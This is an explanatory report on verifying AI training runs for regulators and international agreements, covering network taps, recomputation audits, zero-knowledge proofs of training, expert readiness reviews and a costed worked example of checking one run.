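In a comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's paper on the LessWrong forum, one reader argued that the design attempts too much because a near-term defence only has to produce enough evidence to raise a warning. The commenter would rely mainly on classifying workloads, as the power and telemetry studies do. A warning may well be enough for a domestic regulator, but a rival state has more reason to want recomputation.

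### Telling a fault from a lie

A sample may fail its check because the developer lied, because a stray particle flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or because the auditing software has a bug. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions while training Llama, from which Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 hardware failures a day. Most of these would stop a job without corrupting its results, but a dishonest developer could still blame a failed check on hardware.

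Cankaya warns that the checks stop deterring anyone if the developer can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but that a verifier who treats every mismatch as cheating will soon destroy the agreement with false accusations.

A verifier could easily accuse honest developers by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that faults cause one honest sample in 10,000 to fail. A verifier that checked 3,000 samples and treated any failure as cheating would accuse about a quarter of honest developers. If it instead checked 10,000 samples and made an accusation only after five failures, it would accuse about one honest developer in 270 and still catch about 98 per cent of developers that had falsified 0.1 per cent of their records. A verifier can therefore respond to a single mismatch by drawing more samples. To decide how many failures should trigger an accusation, it needs to know the real fault rate,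 which only trials on honest workloads can establish.

In Cankaya's design, the outcome depends on the kind of failure. A developer that cannot produce data matching a hash fails outright, because it was responsible for storing the data. If the data matches but the recomputed result does not, the two sides investigate. If the auditing clusters disagree with each other, the auditors may be at fault, and the system releases no verdict.

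Repeating the check can separate some of these cases. A mismatch caused by a random error on an auditing machine should disappear the second time, while one caused by a false claim should recur. An error on the developer's machine during the original run would also cause a mismatch every time. The dispute procedure from Arun and colleagues could help distinguish such an error from a false claim, because it traces a disagreement to a single operation in a single training step. One wrong number in an otherwise correct calculation suggests a fault, whereas a substituted dataset should produce discrepancies throughout the step. A dishonest developer might still try to imitate a fault.

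The verifier could also abuse faults by making its own cluster disagree on purpose, which would block a verdict and reveal one bit about the developer's secret data. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance how many faults each may have before the other becomes suspicious. They would also need to agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more, to decide whether the faults came from error or malice. Cankaya leaves those steps to negotiators and asks what they could learn from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons inspections.

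### The four claims

Taps support a compute claim only indirectly, because they do not count FLOP. Hashes from the storage network can confirm how much data the chips read, and a sampled checkpoint shows how many weights the model has. These two numbers are the inputs to the parameter formula. Re-running sampled parts of the training run checks that the computation took place as declared. A tap on the outside link alone would reveal very little about a run's compute.

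Storage taps give stronger evidence about data. They record what the chips read over the storage network, including anything the developer would have preferred to leave out, and the developer has to account for any part of the record that the verifier samples. The taps would miss data already on a chip's own disk.

The verifier can check a run's progress using the hashes that each checkpoint leaves, which it receives at known times. If a developer presented an old checkpoint as its latest, the record would still include the later ones, and the developer would have to mislabel them and hope that the verifier did not sample them. The auditing clusters could also measure a sampled checkpoint's loss and compare it with the figure the developer reported.

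An undeclared run on tapped chips would still have to read data and save checkpoints, so it would leave hashes that the developer could not honestly explain. Taps provide no information about chips in untapped buildings. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover undeclared chips, so a verifier would still need a chip register, inspections or intelligence to find them.

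## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

To repeat part of a training run, a verifier has to put the developer's weights, data and code on some machine, which both sides then have to guard. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would instead run the check on its own computers and give the verifier a short proof that the check passed, without revealing anything else.

### A small example

Suppose Alice has two balls that look identical to Bob, who is colour-blind, and she wants to convince him that their colours differ. Bob takes one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back and secretly chooses whether to swap the balls. He shows them again, and Alice tells him whether he swapped them. If the colours were the same, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers Bob can be confident that the colours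 differ, but he still does not know which ball is which colour.

A developer might prove a statement such as "These are the hashes of a dataset, some starting weights and a training program, and one step of the program turns the starting weights into weights with this other hash." Software turns every calculation in the step into equations that hold only if the calculation is correct. The developer then proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations, without revealing them. A hash function usually replaces the verifier's secret choices, so the developer can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

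With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could show that it had followed a rule without disclosing its data, its weights or, in newer designs, its model's architecture (how the layers fit together). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) states that the guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions instead of trust in a chip vendor, and that checking a proof takes seconds or less. Regulators in Brussels and Beijing could check the same proof without trusting each other's hardware.

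### What earlier systems could prove

Producing a proof takes much longer than checking one. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, the zkLLM system takes about 13 minutes to prove a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. Another system, VeriLoRA, takes two to four minutes to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes a step, proving a run with Llama's 1.2 million steps would take about nine years.

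Proofs of inference are improving quickly. Attestable, a company that sells them, reports proving the output of a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens a second on one H100. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers, describes real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible, but lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

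The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove because a run is long, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the last. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that proves complete training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image classifier.

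Proofs of training take a lot of computation partly because they have to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For a single LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that the proof takes up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time. They also found that the slowest part changed with the proof system and the length of the text, so a chip that sped up one operation might help little overall.

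The other main cause is that proof systems and GPUs use different arithmetic. Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock, while GPUs work with rounded decimals. Whole numbers allow a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm. To check that matrix C is the product of A and B, a verifier picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for repeating the calculation.

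Rounding breaks the shortcut because the two routes add numbers in different orders and can give slightly different answers even when C is correct. Earlier systems therefore converted the model to whole numbers, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. This is acceptable for showing which model answered a question but poorly suited to showing what a cluster of GPUs did for three months.

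*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that proving a full training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the run itself. At that rate, proofs for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. The paper also warns that the proofs would reveal the model's architecture.

### The June 2026 design

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a possible way around this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer would prove only small random samples of the run, using the GPUs' own rounded arithmetic.

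Before training, the developer publishes one hash that fixes everything the run will start from:

commitment = H( H(training specification), R(dataset), R(starting weights) )

H is a hash function and R is the root of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the developer hashes each block of data, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The developer can later prove that a block belongs to the dataset by supplying the block and one hash from each level of the tree, which is about 30 hashes for a billion blocks. The training specification describes one training step in a fixed format, including the layers, number formats, random seeds and the order in which chips combine their results. The specification stays private, though outsiders could work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

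The verifier then chooses some examples from the dataset at random. The developer runs one complete training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. This "genesis proof" ties the published hash to a calculation that GPUs actually performed.

At every training step, the developer's GPUs hash six sets of values in each layer, including its input and output. Each step's hashes go into a chain where each link depends on the one before, so the developer cannot change an old entry without changing all the later ones.

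The developer produces all these hashes itself, so it could invent a consistent set for a calculation that never took place. To guard against this, network taps owned by the verifier would hash the traffic between servers, and the developer's values would have to match. Network cards with signed firmware could do this sooner, but would protect less well against an opponent that could tamper with the firmware or the supply chain.

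The verifier then challenges the developer on randomly chosen parts of the run. Before training, the verifier publishes the hash of a secret random seed. At the end of the run, or of an agreed stretch of it, the verifier signs the latest link in the chain and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and values to check. The developer cannot prepare for the checks because the seed is secret until then, and the published hash prevents the verifier from changing it. To answer quickly, the developer keeps the weights from recent steps. For Llama 3.1 405B, 100 copies of the weights take up 81 terabytes. The developer fails a challenge if it has deleted the data needed to answer and cannot recreate it.

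The developer re-runs the chosen training step on its own GPUs and gives the results to a small public program. This program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a proof that a program ran correctly. The small program checks only that the values match the published hashes and that the sampled calculations are right, without repeating the training step.

Suppose a layer calculated a sampled output of 4 from the inputs 2 and 3 and the weights 0.5 and 1. The program checks that the inputs and weights belong to the hashed data and that 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4. If the layer sent its output to another server, the program also checks that the 4 appears in the traffic the tap recorded. The verifier learns that every check passed but sees none of the numbers.

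For most matrix multiplications, the program checks 4,605 outputs. If 1 per cent of the outputs were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99^4605, or about 1 in 10^20. The proof is about 200 kilobytes, and a laptop can check it in milliseconds.

### A compute limit the developer has to keep proving

The same design can turn a legal threshold into a condition of the proof. The developer adds a limit to its first published hash, for example 10^25 FLOP. Every later proof of a step then includes a running total F:

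F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP in step t, where F(t) must not exceed the limit

The private specification determines the number of FLOP in each step, so the verifier can check the limit without learning the architecture. A model the size of Llama, trained on 16 million tokens a step, uses about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP per step and would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 257,000 steps. The developer could not produce a valid proof for any step after that. Because the developer proves only the sampled steps, the total depends partly on steps that nobody has checked. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a possible upgrade that would cover every step, but they do not consider it ready.

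A developer could try to stay under the limit by doing more work than it declared. If the model were wider than declared, its weights would not fit the declared shape of the Merkle tree. If it had extra layers, the recorded calculations would not join up. Extra steps would appear in the taps' count of exchanges between servers. Extra data takes a few more checks. If the developer trained on α times the declared data, opening Q randomly chosen inputs would catch it with probability:

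1 − α^(−Q)

Two checks give a 99 per cent chance of catching a developer that used ten times the declared data, and 49 checks give the same chance if it used 10 per cent more than declared. A developer that left out data to report 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP as 9.5 × 10^24 would face a 99 per cent chance of detection after ten checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit in these ways would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a whole run.

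Developers could also promise that a run includes no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier flags less than a set share of the data. Checking claims about data would require much denser sampling, because a small amount of disguised material does not change the run's overall structure.

The running total covers only one declared run on tapped machines, so it would miss a secret branch continued elsewhere. Cankaya argues that even a trustworthy FLOP total is not enough to prevent covert development, because it contains little information about which models a developer trains or how it uses them.

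### What the checks would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated the cost for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million.

| Item | Cost | Share of budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model |
| Hashing values at every step | $0.5–1.5 million | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for faster software |
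| Storing recent weights | About $50,000 a year | Under 0.1% | Projected |
| Genesis proof | About $1,000 | Under 0.01% | Projected |
| Proofs for random challenges | About $326,000 | 0.33% | Projected |
| Total | $2–10 million | About 2–10% | Mostly projected |

In tests with a 7-billion-weight version of Llama on eight H100s, making training repeatable slowed it by 1.6 per cent with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent with 4,096 and 8.2 per cent with 8,192, so longer texts would probably slow it further. The overhead is much lower than that of the methods described earlier for matching results across different types of GPU, because the developer repeats the work on the same type.

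The tests did not cover a common way of training large models, in which the GPUs inside a server share each matrix multiplication. The GPUs must then exchange data in a way that is not repeatable at full speed, and the best repeatable setting cut the bandwidth of these exchanges by 64 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this could add 6 to 10 per cent to the time for each step. Elsewhere they expect the effect to be small, because the chips can calculate while they communicate, and they propose custom software to remove it. Hashing may also take more time than the table shows, since a simpler version of the software added 1.6 to 3.3 per cent. With all the higher figures, the total added time would be about 20 per cent.

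Nobody has built the proof software, so any cost estimate depends on assumptions about speed, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues admit may be optimistic. They estimate that proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. But their calculation uses a batch of 2,048 tokens, while Llama's steps had up to 16 million, so one such proof would cover about an eight-thousandth of a step that size. At Meta's reported speed, an H100 could train on 2,048 tokens in about 12 seconds, and the proof would take roughly two million times as much GPU time. For the same amount of training, proving therefore takes no less computation than Baker and colleagues estimated, and the total is low because the developer proves so little of the run.

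The protection this gives depends on the number of challenges. The $326,000 budget pays for only ten full-step proofs. If a developer had falsified 1 per cent of its steps, ten random steps would have about a 10 per cent chance of including a false one. The budget also pays for 10,000 cheaper challenges, each checking a single operation. About 100 of these would check an operation in a falsified step, though not necessarily a false calculation. In their security analysis, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that the verifier samples 1,000 steps, which would reduce the chance of missing all the false ones to about 1 in 23,000. A thousand full-step proofs would cost about $14 million, more than everything in the table.

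### Is 36 months realistic?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029. They compare this with six to ten years for special verification chips. Their estimate depends on progress on thirteen open problems, three of which they consider critical.

The riskiest part is proving the backward pass in the GPUs' own arithmetic. Nobody has done this for a language model. Their target is a model of one million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and they acknowledge that the protocol will need a redesign if this fails.

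The other two critical problems look more like ordinary engineering. The first is making attention repeatable for long texts with a slowdown of less than 5 per cent. The repeatable version of attention's backward pass is currently 23 to 82 per cent slower. The second is matching the bytes on a network cable to the values in the model, which is difficult because chips often send partial sums and the format changes with the software's settings.

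The remaining ten include reducing the computation the proofs require, supporting other brands of chip, building a tap that both sides can inspect, and writing software to convert ordinary training code into the required specification. Telling hardware faults from cheating may be among the hardest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of ten million GPU-hours. If the run had 100,000 steps and the verifier challenged 1,000 of them in full, about one to ten honest steps would fail because of these errors.

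The first version would cover only the pre-training of dense models. That excludes much of what leading developers do now:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** The model chooses which sub-networks process each token as it runs, so the developer would also have to hash and prove those choices.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Since the training text does not exist in advance, the developer could publish the random seeds instead and prove that the model at that stage would have written the same text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can grade, such as whether code passes its tests.
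- **Several data centres.** The verifier would need a tap on every link between servers, including links that belong to other companies.
- **Traffic inside a server.** Taps on the network cannot see it, so the developer's own hashes would be the only record of those exchanges.

Three years seems possible for a demonstration on a dense model if somebody soon proves a backward pass at small scale, but it seems too short for a leading model that uses several of the excluded methods. Resources are also modest so far. *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), on the funding site Manifund, requests about $8,000 a month for one co-author's follow-up project, which would start with compute limits for pre-training. According to the proposal, the most likely failure is finding only secure protocols with too much overhead or low-overhead ones that attackers can beat.

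Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" that could replace the auditing clusters in the network-tap design if the proofs mature. Training in 8-bit whole numbers might also help. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that it would avoid the rounding problem and make Freivalds' shortcut usable, but no leading developer yet pre-trains a model entirely that way.

### Proving a result instead of the whole run

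Four months after the June proposal, Liang and colleagues still called proofs of the full training process "prohibitively expensive". Their system, zkLLMPoT, proves how well a finished or partly trained checkpoint performs. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to the weights. The verifier then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it without revealing the weights. The developer cannot tune the model to the text because it has already committed to the weights.

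This could help verify claims about progress, including compliance with any future limits based on loss. A longer training run does not require more computation for the proof, which covers only the forward pass. For a passage of 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 68 minutes per passage. A thousand passages would then take about 47 GPU-days, though the proof would need more memory than one GPU has.

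The proof uses a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, so the loss could differ slightly from the developer's own figure. It contains no evidence about the training data or the compute used. The verifier would also need dated records, such as hashes from storage taps, to rule out an old checkpoint.

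## How reviewers rate the readiness of each method

The researchers who designed the zero-knowledge proof of training forecast a working version within 36 months. Since late 2024, several broader reviews have compared many methods. They mostly agree that a verifier could use cloud records and inspectors soon, and that logs on chips and cryptographic proofs need years more research. Their ratings differ partly because they assume different opponents.

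### What each review measured

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, so they assumed any cheater would be a well-resourced state. They roughly estimated how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop. They concluded that states with the political will could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, but that the vast majority of methods still needed years of research.

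In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues assumed a similar opponent, a state determined to hide its violations. They drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to list each method's strengths, weaknesses and unsolved problems.

Harack, Trager and colleagues rated types of agreement instead of methods in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They asked whether states could verify each type today and after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

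In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product, "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The scale measures how mature the engineering is, so a mechanism can count as deployable even if a dishonest owner could fool it.

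| Method | Review, date and assumed opponent | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Ansari, April 2026, no fixed opponent | Deployable now, but each provider sees only its own customers |
| Checks on customers' identity | Ansari, April 2026, no fixed opponent | Near-term; the difficulty is coordinating providers |
| Power and telemetry | Ansari, April 2026, no fixed opponent | Deployable with cooperative owners; near-term against evasion |
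| Power and telemetry | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024, state | Probably difficult, but easier with temporary access to code |
| Power and telemetry | Baker and colleagues, 2025, state | Could work with existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
| Logs and meters on chips | Ansari, April 2026, no fixed opponent | Compute meters require R&D |
| Logs and meters on chips | Baker and colleagues, 2025, state | Most transparent option, but with severe security problems |
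| Re-running declared work | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024, state | Needs computers both sides trust, "a tall order" |
| Network taps | Baker and colleagues, 2025, state | Could work with existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Cryptographic proofs of training | Ansari, April 2026, no fixed opponent | Among the least mature mechanisms |
| Inspectors counting chips | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024, state | Could start immediately, given access |
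| Whistleblowers and interviews | Baker and colleagues, 2025, state | Simple and proven elsewhere, but of unclear effectiveness |
| Any rule on data-centre computation | Harack and colleagues, 2025, state | Not verifiable today; verifiable after five years of serious effort |

### Why the ratings differ

Power measurement has the widest spread of ratings in the table, and the highest and lowest could both be right, depending on whether a company or a state is cheating. A company that fakes its power readings needs its engineers to stay quiet, and it risks fines if any of them goes to the regulator. A state can order its staff to keep quiet, have its intelligence agencies try to defeat the sensors, and ignore fines. Baker and colleagues similarly say that the usefulness of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

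Three of the four reviews assumed that the opponent was a state. Scher and Thiergart left domestic regulation and less capable opponents to future work. A regulator checking companies on its own territory can therefore treat many of the low ratings as too pessimistic for its purposes. Ansari suggests, for instance, that cooperative providers could use the counters already on their chips for domestic rules in the near term.

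Experts disagree about readiness even when they assume the same opponent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, reported no consensus on whether verification hardware built into AI systems could work between states. Estimates ranged from production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Ratings also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. By November, Kimpson and colleagues had published a false-alarm rate for simulated data centres, and Kimpson had published one for a real chip. Both results advanced the method, but neither was a field trial, and the recordings from the real chip totalled only 23.4 hours.

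Cloud billing and NVIDIA's location tool already run at large scale, but neither was built to catch a developer lying about a training run. Most of the other evidence comes from simulations, small machines and models far smaller than the leading ones. The ratings are therefore expert judgments about how well these results will hold on large clusters and against developers determined to cheat.

The reviews also share experts. Aaron Scher contributed to two of the four reviews and Miles Brundage to another pair. Both took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN brief, along with Mauricio Baker and Benjamin Harack. Agreement among the reviews is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be.

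### Six layers of evidence

Since no method is both ready and hard to fool, Baker and colleagues propose combining six "layers" of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices, one being network taps and the other sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In a complete system, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

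The layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the other three until researchers solve many problems. These include building network taps and small computing clusters that both sides trust, and developing tests for data designed to fool a partial re-run.

Using several layers raises the chance of detection. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a cheat and failed independently, at least one would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time, above the 77 per cent needed in the earlier deterrence example. If two of the three always failed together, the chance would drop to 75 per cent, just below what is needed. The three hardware layers are at risk of failing together, since a chip in a secret building may have no logging firmware, tap or power sensor.

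### Chips outside the system

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, including those by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues. It lists the measures in each proposal, which indicates how popular each measure is but not how ready it is. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors and a register of chip locations, four include cryptographic proofs of training, and three include re-running declared work.

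They then asked which part of an agreement would fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. They expect it to be the search for chips that are already hidden. They expect control of monitored chips to keep working, because inspectors who cannot establish what a data centre is doing could switch it off as a last resort. They also expect governments to be able to track new chips, since only a handful of companies can make them.

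Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Its search covered only large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A cluster just below that size, running at the speed Meta achieved with Llama, could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

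### Inference first, or training directly

In late 2026, researchers were debating which kind of check to build first. Lui (2026) describes two options in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips only run permitted, finished models, which could support a coordinated halt to training. Training verification would let training continue and check that it stayed within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui cites *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project that proposes starting with inference and adding verified training later.

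The case for starting with inference is that the verifier's job is much simpler. Auditors can check each answer separately, and they do not have to decide which training is acceptable, because all training would be forbidden.

Inference also needs far less communication than ordinary training, so inspectors could restrict the links between machines. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. The online analysis *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a rack of about 100 chips serving text needs to receive only about 20 kilobytes a second. If inspectors capped each rack at 100 kilobytes a second, sending an 810-gigabyte update for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about three months. The analysis concludes that governments could securely install such a limit with a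 year's preparation.

The checks would also make a pause in training less disruptive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a blogger who claims no expertise, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that verification tools would let them reopen. Some of those tools are advancing. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular answer, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

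Reinforcement learning is the biggest problem for this plan. A developer could generate attempts at tasks on monitored chips, since this is inference, and calculate the updates on a much smaller number of hidden chips. The online analysis assumes that a state might hide 5 per cent of its chips, and notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of 15 per cent. The developer would still have to move data past the monitors, but the analysis judges that current prototypes would allow this.

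It lists three stricter measures, any one of which would probably make such training impractical with today's methods:

- **Accounting for the chips' work.** Verifiers would confirm that declared inference takes up more than 95 per cent of the chips' calculations or memory. No one had demonstrated a robust version.
- **Wiping memory every few minutes.** Amodo's tests suggest that a wipe currently takes far longer, even without the disks.
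- **Recomputing outputs more exactly.** Hidden data would have to make up less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic, compared with about 1 per cent in current prototypes.

A later note to the analysis rates the first and third measures more favorably than before, as probably workable. According to the note, any of the three would probably slow training for at least a year, unless AI systems quickly invent training methods that need less communication.

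The argument for verifying training directly is that it requires developers and governments to give up less than a halt would. Amodei opposes a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland replied that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that they are serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Someone who shares Amodei's view has little use for a check that works only while nobody is training. Training verification could support milder limits, and a temporary halt would also need it once training resumed.

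However, training verification is harder, and none of the methods in the table has passed a trial on a leading training run. A developer could also evade it with the same reinforcement learning trick, by sending attempts from declared machines to hidden ones. The objection is therefore more a reason to look harder for hidden chips than to prefer either option. Lui warns against putting most of the money and political effort into inference-only checks, but she does not argue for abandoning them or going straight to training verification.

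Which method a domestic regulator should choose depends on the rule it has to enforce. A European regulator needs to know how much compute a run has used, and an inference-only check cannot show that. Such a check would not have suited Anthropic's delay either, because the company did not promise to stop all training.

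## Checking one run from start to finish, with costs

A hypothetical run shows how these methods could work together, what they would cost and what they would miss. Suppose a developer trains a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s for about $100 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that published estimates for such runs range from $60 million to $120 million.

A run of this size is still realistic for a leading developer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted on the LessWrong forum. A reply there pointed out that the largest models could still have used more.

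To keep the sums simple, this example assumes that every step uses 16 million tokens. The 15.6 trillion training tokens then take 975,000 steps of about six seconds each, and the run uses 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If the chips train for 90 per cent of the time, the run lasts about 75 days and uses 29.5 million chip-hours. Each chip-hour costs about $3.40, so a day on the whole cluster costs about $1.3 million.

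The verifier is a regulator in the developer's own country. It can demand weekly records, which goes further than the AI Act, and it has a trusted cluster of 512 H100s. No regulator has yet checked a run this way.

### Before the start

The developer first files a plan that lists the chips, the number of steps, the batch size and the expected speed. The regulator uses these to forecast that the run will process about 1.5 trillion tokens a week and cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP around day 20, near step 257,000.

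The developer then publishes hashes of the training program, the dataset and the starting weights. The regulator checks that the starting weights come from the agreed random seed and not from a partly trained model.

Both sides also need to know how much the results differ when the same steps are repeated honestly. The developer can train the first 1,000 steps twice, which takes less than two hours each time, and the regulator can repeat them on the trusted cluster in about two days. The differences between the results can help them choose a tolerance for later checks. None of this has to delay the run, because the developer can hash the data while preparing it and continue training while the regulator works.

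### Each week

Every 100 steps, or roughly every ten minutes, the developer saves a full checkpoint in case of a crash and sends the regulator a hash of it. Each message also includes the previous hash, so the messages form a chain like the one in the zero-knowledge design. The hashes for the whole run take up only about 300 kilobytes.

A hash of the weights is not enough for a re-run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the developer must also commit to the optimiser's state, the position in the data, the state of the random-number generators and the number formats. Without these, the regulator could load the right weights and still get the wrong result.

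At the end of the week, the developer reports its steps, tokens, interruptions and chip-hours, and the regulator compares them with the forecast. The regulator then picks one stretch of 1,000 steps at random and re-runs it on the trusted cluster, which takes about 2.2 days. It also runs the memorisation tests designed by Choi and colleagues on every stretch from that week, which takes about 2.6 days. So the results are ready about five days after the week ends, when the oldest steps are twelve days old.

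Training should continue during those five days. If the developer had to wait for approval every week, its cluster would stand idle at $1.3 million a day, and the delays would cost far more than the checks.

### What a dated hash proves

Suppose the developer says on day 30 that the run has reached step 390,000 and gives the regulator a hash for that step the same day. If the developer later hands over a checkpoint that matches the hash, the checkpoint must have existed by day 30, because nobody can construct data to fit an existing hash. The re-run then tests whether training produced the checkpoint.

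The hash shows only that the hashed data existed by the date the developer released the hash. The developer could have secretly trained the whole model a year earlier and then released the hashes on a plausible schedule, so that a finished model looked 40 per cent trained.

The regulator can close this gap by publishing a random number every Monday morning. Choi and colleagues already allow a new seed whenever new data arrives during a run. If the seed for each week's data order also depended on the regulator's number, the developer could not have trained on the data in that order before Monday. The checkpoint must then have been made after the number was published and before the hash was submitted.

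### Withheld checkpoints and branches

Even an accurately dated checkpoint may not be the newest one. The developer could copy the checkpoint from step 390,000 to other chips and continue training it there. Every hash from the declared run would still arrive on time and every re-run would still succeed, because the developer would be doing the declared work as well.

Such a branch needs few chips. From day 30 to the end of the declared run, 1,000 H100s could add about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4 per cent of the run's total. That may be enough to matter, because about 2 per cent of a model's original compute was enough for a large gain in the synthetic-data study described earlier.

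Accounting for every chip-hour makes the branch harder to hide. In 75 days the 16,384 chips have 29.5 million chip-hours, and the declared steps account for about 26.5 million. The developer attributes the remaining 10 per cent to downtime. If it had invented all of that downtime, the chips could have performed 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP in those hours, more than twice what the branch needed. The regulator can use repair records, power readings and the restart history to check much of the downtime. If 1 per cent of the chip-hours remain unexplained, the developer could still hide a smaller branch of up to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

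The accounts also have to cover the developer's other chips, using allocation logs like those proposed by Dean and Larsen. A company with 350,000 H100s would be using less than 5 per cent of them for this run. One per cent of the fleet's time over 75 days is about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly a quarter of the declared run's compute. McCandlish's disclosure makes this more worrying, because a company that can build a leading model with less compute can hide the work in a smaller gap in the accounts.

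A regulator can therefore be confident that a checkpoint existed by a given date, and fairly confident that the declared chips did little else. It can never be sure that no newer version exists on chips it does not know about. The most it can do is require the developer to sign a statement that the declared checkpoint is the latest, so that a whistleblower or a stray record could prove that this specific statement was a lie.

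### What "40 per cent complete" means

On day 30 the developer could honestly say that the run was 40 per cent complete, having finished 390,000 of 975,000 planned steps. The regulator can check the 390,000 steps but not the 975,000 total, because the remaining steps have not happened. If the developer later extends the run to 1.2 million steps, the same checkpoint will have been 32.5 per cent of the way through. If the loss stops improving and the developer stops at 600,000 steps, it will have been 65 per cent of the way through.

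The size of the updates gives some evidence of how long the developer plans to train, because developers usually shrink the updates on a schedule that depends on the planned length of the run. A re-run confirms the schedule used so far. It shows that the developer has been training as if it would stop at step 975,000, but the developer can still change the plan.

The percentage also depends on what the developer counts. If reinforcement learning later uses as much compute as pre-training, a run that has finished 40 per cent of its pre-training has finished only 20 per cent of the total.

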